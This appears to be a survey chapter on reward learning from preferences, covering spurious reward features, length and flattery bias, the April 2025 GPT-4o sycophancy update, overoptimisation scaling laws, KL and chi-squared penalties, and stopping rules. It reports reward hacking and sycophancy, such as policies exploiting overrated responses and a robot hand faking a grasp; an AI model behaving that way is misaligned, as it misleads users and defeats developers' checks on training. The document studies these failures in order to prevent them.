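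*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid tasks, each with a misleading feature. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. An agent rewarded for still water can then earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

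Whether a run learned the intended goal or a misleading one depended partly on chance. On one task, where the agent had to cross a row of lava, five runs of ordinary training included both outcomes, and their average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Repeating the fit with different random seeds and comparing the resulting policies can therefore expose the problem, unless all the runs make the same mistake.

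To address this, the researchers picked the trajectories whose rank would be most informative about the reward model's weights, and placed each one in a single ranked list. With the same number of questions, this raised the average return on the lava task to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The method had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". It is sensitive to noise because a trajectory's place in the list determines how it compares with every other. It also selects from existing trajectories, so it can help only if some of them separate the two features.

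### Asking people for their reasons

A stated reason for a preference can distinguish two features that no trajectory separates. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on robot tasks with two cubes, where the robot should always handle the larger one. In each task, the larger cube had the same colour throughout training, and they swapped the colours for the test.

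The method represents both the trajectory and the reason ("the cube is larger") as vectors. It splits the trajectory's vector into two parts, one along the reason's vector and one at right angles to it. Training requires the first part to explain the preference and pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for the two trajectories. The table gives accuracy after the colour swap on the task of picking up the larger cube, with camera images as input.

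| Training data | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Four tasks | 53.3% | 96.0% |

The swap cut the reward model's accuracy from 87% to 16.7%, far worse than guessing, so the model must have relied mostly on colour. Training on four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. In a version that used object positions instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54.0% to 78.3%.

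These experiments had favourable conditions. A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and in the cube tasks every reason was correct and named the one feature that mattered, whereas people may leave out their real reason or not know it. All the experiments were also in simulation, and the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so they had fewer chances to exploit the reward model than a policy that explores freely.

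### Transferring a reward to new objects

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with changes of environment. For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush may later find modelling clay and a toothbrush on the table. The toothbrush is more like the paintbrush in name and shape, but the robot should pack the clay if the person wants to pack art supplies.

Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time Rewards keeps the learned reward function fixed and changes the input it scores. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary robot behaviour in the same scenes and describes the person's likely intent. When new objects appear, the language model matches each one either to a training object with the same role or to a "distractor" category. For example, if clay has the role that a paintbrush had in training, the reward function scores the clay as if it were the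 paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects and measured how often the reward picked the trajectory the person would prefer. The method beat the best alternative by about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking a language model without giving it the intent. On a real robot arm, the method also gave higher scores to trajectories that handled the right objects.

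The reward in these experiments came from demonstrations rather than comparisons, although the matching step would work with either. That step corrects only mistakes about what an object is for. It leaves positions unchanged, so it wouldn't have helped the feeding robot, whose reward was wrong about where the spoon should be. It also depends on the language model inferring the right intent at the right level of generality, and the system cannot abstain when the intent is unclear.

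### Length and style in language models

For a language model, the misleading features are often stylistic. Longer answers tend to be more complete, so people often prefer them, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several other such features, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

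Measuring such a bias requires pairs of responses that differ in one feature and little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to add a feature, then rewrite them again to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The paper also tested four public reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

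The reward models chose the response with the added feature more than 60% of the time on average, and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs. People only slightly favored jargon in the training data, choosing the response that contained it 54.4% of the time when the other did not. The reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon from this data.

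A strong preference isn't always an error, though. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Someone who looked only at how often the reward models favoured lists would wrongly conclude that this was their worst bias.

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the losing response had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement did not fall for every feature. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

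| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The original reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more often than people did, so training them to penalise these features overcorrected. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be noise. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models.

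This method requires someone to name the misleading features in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* by changing the features that should matter. A language model lists the qualities a good answer needs, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Because neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences in style.

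A 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench with the new training, up from 81.2% with ordinary training. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest. With n = 32, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new reward model's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary one's 21.9%, and the rest were ties. The advantage grew with n, which is encouraging because a larger n gives more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges also have style biases, so the judge may share some of the errors it is supposed to detect.

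### Side effects of a length penalty

Developers have tried several ways to keep reward models from favoring longer responses. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and learning separate scores for quality and length so that the policy trains only on the quality score. Any of these can make answers shorter, but the answers may not get better, because the policy may start to exploit some other feature that the reward model overrates.

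In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

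Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those and response length would have judged the length penalty a success. The penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the drop in accuracy elsewhere, because training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these two tendencies on accuracy from the effect of brevity itself.

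No score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from a harmful one, even if the true reward of every response is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the policy at the start of training. The test scores stay the same, but depending on the starting policy, the correction works cleanly, works with side effects, shifts the problem to another feature or removes something useful.

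One published correction for length bias estimates how reward varies with length and removes the trend. Across all prompts in one test set, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. On mathematics problems, the same four favoured longer responses more than before.

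Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none was reported in enough detail to show that it removed one bias without creating another. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using best-of-n sampling, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness. These measurements can only catch side effects on features that someone thought to track.

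### Agreement with the user

A reward model may learn to reward flattery or agreement because the people giving feedback prefer the wrong answer, whereas the feeding robot's error came from data that failed to separate two features. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

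Optimisation can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition for this from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If a user states something false, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the reference policy's responses that agree than for those that correct the user. Here r is the learned reward of a response and β is the weight on the KL penalty.

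Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means people choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. With β = 0.25, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25), or 7.4, and the policy agrees 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it agrees 97% of the time.

The bias toward flattery varies between models. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the four reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. Language models used as judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

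*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested the problem by planting flattering phrases in part of a preference dataset, so that flattery became a strong but unreliable sign of quality. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model was generally less accurate on ordinary examples than models trained to filter out these signals, especially when there were many planted phrases. During policy training, a developer can watch for the problem by asking the policy the same factual question with and without a false user opinion and tracking how often the answer changes.

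### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour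 agreeable answers.

An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), put more of the blame on user feedback, saying that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But neither this statement nor the longer account isolates the effect of user feedback. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. User ratings likely contributed to the problem, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have caused it alone.

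Before release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. But no test required for release measured sycophancy. The trial also relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well on it. The best warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

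Restoring the old version fixed the immediate problem but did not show how to use such ratings safely. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and block a release over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

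## How far to optimise against the learned reward

As a policy trains on a learned reward, its true reward typically rises to a peak and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. The policy first corrects faults that the reward model scores correctly, then starts to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Training past the peak is called overoptimisation, and finding the peak requires information beyond the learned reward.

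To measure how optimisation affects summary quality, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies on an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked them less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the paper's final policy.

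The same thing happens with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports results for a medical model trained on rubric scores and evaluated on a different, harder medical test. Its test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training reward kept rising to 72%.

But a flawed reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so optimising the reward does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of methods that select among finished responses. In that analysis, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors.

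### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

Tracing the curve precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model and tracked its score from the gold model.

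They optimised against the learned reward with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses without changing any weights, and its KL divergence from the reference policy has an exact formula.

To derive it, rank all possible responses by learned reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

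KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

if no two responses tie. The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows so slowly because each further unit of KL takes almost three times as many samples.

### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and measured the gain in gold reward from the starting point. Two formulas fitted their curves well:

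- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested successfully up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

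Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd

The following example uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Gain with best-of-n | Gain with reinforcement learning |
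|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | below 0 | 1.39 |
| 400 | below 0 | 0.02 |

Best-of-n peaks at n ≈ 1,400 here. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so in practice the compute needed for sampling limits the damage. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because a few more hours of training can take the policy well past the peak.

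Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping too late loses more of the possible gain than stopping too early. Whatever the coefficients, a policy with a quarter of the ideal KL divergence gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one with four times the ideal divergence gets 61%.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peak gains. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell as size increased. Because the peak gain depends exponentially on α/β, a modest fall in β raises it a lot. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain.

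More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss comes from model size or from data.

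Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between learned and gold reward was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a much more capable policy would exploit a reward model no faster.

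Reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A divergence of 10 is therefore large for best-of-n but small for PPO, so a safe limit for best-of-n can't be carried over to PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against learned reward instead of KL divergence, although PPO reached a higher peak.

The gold reward model is a neural network trained on human labels, so these experiments measure only how far the smaller models depart from it, not any gap between what labelers chose and what people wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from the 2017 preference experiments that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold reward model that made the same mistake as the raters would have scored this as a success.

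### Types of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the causes of this failure into four types, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves.

In regressional Goodhart, the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. If both are normally distributed, the true reward rises by

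Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for each unit of learned reward. With variances of 1 and 0.25, that is 0.8. The improvement is smaller than the learned reward suggests, but it never reverses, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall after the peak.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation takes the policy outside the range in which the learned relationship holds, as when the feeding robot moved its spoon behind the person's head. Gao and colleagues expect this type to account for most of the β term.

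Causal Goodhart occurs when the policy optimises a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. The language models in these experiments were too weak to do this, and the researchers warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

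### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The learner sees M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

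σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound.

The first bound comes from K. The reference policy picks responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its choice, measured from the average, is normally distributed around zero. For any t above 0, a standard inequality limits how far a policy within KL divergence K can raise the average:

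gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. The learner can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for prompts where none of the compared responses is suitable.

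With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the second bound is √(2 × log 6,001), or about 4.17 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, it is about 4.69, only 12% higher.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a policy whose gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are both large. This is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, so a tighter proof couldn't change the bound's square-root-of-a-logarithm shape. They conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). Beyond that point the bound levels off without falling, so it shows where more optimisation can no longer help but doesn't show where it starts to do harm.

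The model's strongest assumption is that rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise through features that responses share. The parameter p represents this generalisation only crudely, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the limit depends on its inputs than for setting a particular limit.

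To test the shape, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They fitted reward models of three sizes to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each fitted model, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their learned reward, which imitates the ideal policy under a KL penalty. The table shows the share of variation in peak gold reward (R²) that each formula explained with reweighting. Best-of-n gave similar results.

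| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion, exact labels | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely separate √log M from log M, because the two curves, when scaled to meet at both ends, differ by at most about 4% of their total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger reward models with exact labels, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels.

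None of these tests involved training a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting only choose among responses that the reference policy already writes, and with 8,192 responses best-of-n can't exceed a KL divergence of about 8. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that often writes responses the reference policy would almost never write, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

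### Does limiting KL divergence help?

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did no more than early stopping would. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so it only widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

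*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the penalty raised the gold score PPO reached, but by less than correcting the reward model as the policy changed. This is compatible with the penalty working like early stopping, because tuning it then amounts to choosing a better stopping point.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

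Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t² under the reference policy, for every t above 1. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average learned reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses gains the same 20 at a divergence of 0.0013. By making the errors rarer and larger, a policy can achieve this gain at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true reward stays about the same. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0013 could raise the average error by at most 0.05.

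The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

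Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is unlikely. Suppose that the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model scores every response correctly except those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors are light-tailed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to these middling responses, whose true reward is never above 1. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao's gold rewards fell even though public reward models appear light-tailed, but they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails.

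Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of a penalty but change what it measures. They start from a learned reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on the reference policy's behaviour, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

The true and learned gains are both in standard deviations under the reference policy π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π₀ under the trained policy π, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a learned gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the trained policy may be worse than the reference policy.

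KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² penalises a policy much more heavily for behaviour that was rare in training. In the earlier example, where a region contains 0.1% of the training trajectories and half of the new policy's, the KL divergence is only about 2.8, but χ² is about 249.

In control tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, not just which actions they choose, because small changes in action can add up. In one simulation, a policy gave diabetic patients slightly less insulin at each step. It stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, but the patients' blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

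| Penalty | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| None | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | Same as on actions |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | Same as on actions |

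For glucose control, including states in the penalty accounted for nearly all the improvement, and switching from KL to χ² added little. For the language model, where a response is a single action, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty. Only the language model used a learned reward. The flawed rewards in the control tasks were formulas, such as one that overweighted the cost of insulin.

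These findings conflict less than they seem to. Almost any sensible KL limit beats training to the end without one. But the limit only controls how far the policy moves from its starting point, not which responses become more common. A few responses whose learned reward is far too high can cancel the improvement, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that the policy is still good.

### A stopping rule for the worst case

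Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the peak geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The policies possible in a given environment then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in which return increases. If the directions for the learned and true rewards are less than 90° apart, moving straight along the learned one raises both returns. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true return.

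Suppose the learned reward is at most an angle θ from the true one. If the policy's current direction makes an angle φ with the learned reward, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. Once that exceeds 90°, the true reward might be falling. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

(increase in learned return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the learned reward vector)

With θ = 30° and a learned reward of length 1, the threshold is a gain of 0.5 per unit of distance. A policy might gain 1.0 per unit at first, 0.7 after reaching one face and 0.4 after reaching a second. It should stop at the second face, because the gain beyond it is below the threshold, even though the learned reward is still rising.

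Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops training when any possible true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the real one would have kept rising. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

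The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the rule may not protect the policy at all. Experts can evaluate some behaviour directly to help estimate θ, but measuring distances between policies in large environments takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. For a language model, the useful part of the rule is its warning sign, which is that the learned reward rises less and less for each unit of change in the policy. Further training is then more likely to do harm.

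### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of response y and fits it to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The policy can still get worse, even though there is no separate score for it to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with weak KL constraints often did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning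 fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d did about equally well.

This happens because comparisons constrain only the differences in reward between the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives equally often. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. Every policy that gives A and B equal probability fits these data equally well, including one that answers C 98% of the time. If an ordinary reward model gives C an unjustified score, this does harm only if later training moves the policy towards C, whereas in DPO, fitting the comparisons can itself move probability to C.

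Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on the preference comparisons had no visible relationship with the quality of the summaries, so it was little help in predicting overoptimisation. Larger models and IPO were less prone to overoptimisation. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still eventually fell.

### Choosing a stopping point

Neither the learned reward nor the training loss can show when true performance peaks. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a run in which both kept improving to the end, while performance on a separate benchmark peaked about 55% of the way through. A practical stopping rule therefore relies on a measure that training doesn't optimise.

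1. **Test the reward model with best-of-n first.** Draw 64 responses per prompt from the reference policy and have people compare the reward model's choices for n = 4, 16 and 64 with ordinary responses. If quality already falls within this range, improve the reward model before training on it. If quality keeps rising, that is encouraging but not sufficient, since reinforcement learning goes much further.

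2. **Save checkpoints at even intervals of d.** Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so evenly spaced steps will do. With a penalty, use the measured divergence. In a control task, also check which states the policy visits.

3. **Judge each checkpoint against the reference policy.** Use the same prompts throughout, and human comparisons where possible. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to distinguish 65% from 60% reliably. About 1,600 per checkpoint would be enough.

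4. **Estimate where the peak will be.** Dividing Gao's formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, so plotting R/d against log d should give a straight line with slope −β. If the gain is 0.92 at d = 2 and 1.29 at d = 4, then β is about 0.2, α is about 0.6 and the peak is near d = 7.4. The estimate is fragile. Had the second gain come out as 1.20, the predicted peak would have been near 5.4. Use it to decide where to put the next checkpoints, not to skip judging them.

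5. **Stop early when in doubt.** If several checkpoints are too close to separate, take the one with the smallest divergence, because overshooting costs more than undershooting. Stop sooner still if a specific fault is getting worse, such as padding or agreement with false claims, even if the overall win rate is still rising.

6. **Judge the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.** The best of several noisy results is usually partly luck, so its original win rate is likely to be too high. If the reward model, the comparisons or the optimiser changes, repeat the procedure, since the old KL divergence no longer marks the peak.

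## Updating the reward model and allowing for its uncertainty

Stopping early limits the damage from an outdated reward model, but it also gives up any gains from longer training. Developers who want to train further can ask people to compare examples of the policy's new behaviour and refit the reward model to their answers. Alternatively, they can keep the current reward model and lower the scores it has little basis for.

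### Comparisons from the start of training only

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tests whether it matters when comparisons are gathered. Some agents learned from comparisons spread throughout training, and others from comparisons all gathered at the beginning. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers. On the simulated robots, both groups got 700 answers. On the Atari games, the first group got 5,500 and the second 5,000.

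Agents did poorly when their reward models were trained only on early comparisons. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An agent encounters different situations as it learns, so the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained much more information about losing points than about winning them.

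The two groups had nearly the same number of answers, so timing explains the difference better than quantity does. The results are averages over only five runs per robot task and three per game, which is enough to show a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

But new comparisons don't always fix a reward model. They didn't in the 50-round test by Tien and colleagues, perhaps partly because the same policy kept training throughout.

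### When to ask, and which answers to keep

At the start, the reward model needs enough comparisons to point the agent in a sensible direction. Later, it needs comparisons of behaviour that didn't exist at the start. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. After T frames of training, they collected the rest at a rate proportional to

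2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate of new comparisons halves by 2 million frames and falls to a tenth by 18 million. The Atari runs started with 500 comparisons, and their rate halved by 5 million frames instead of 2 million. Over 50 million frames, about half of the later comparisons therefore fall in the first 12 million. The Atari reward model was also fitted to the initial comparisons before the agent began training, so that the agent wouldn't get stuck in a bad policy learned from random scores.

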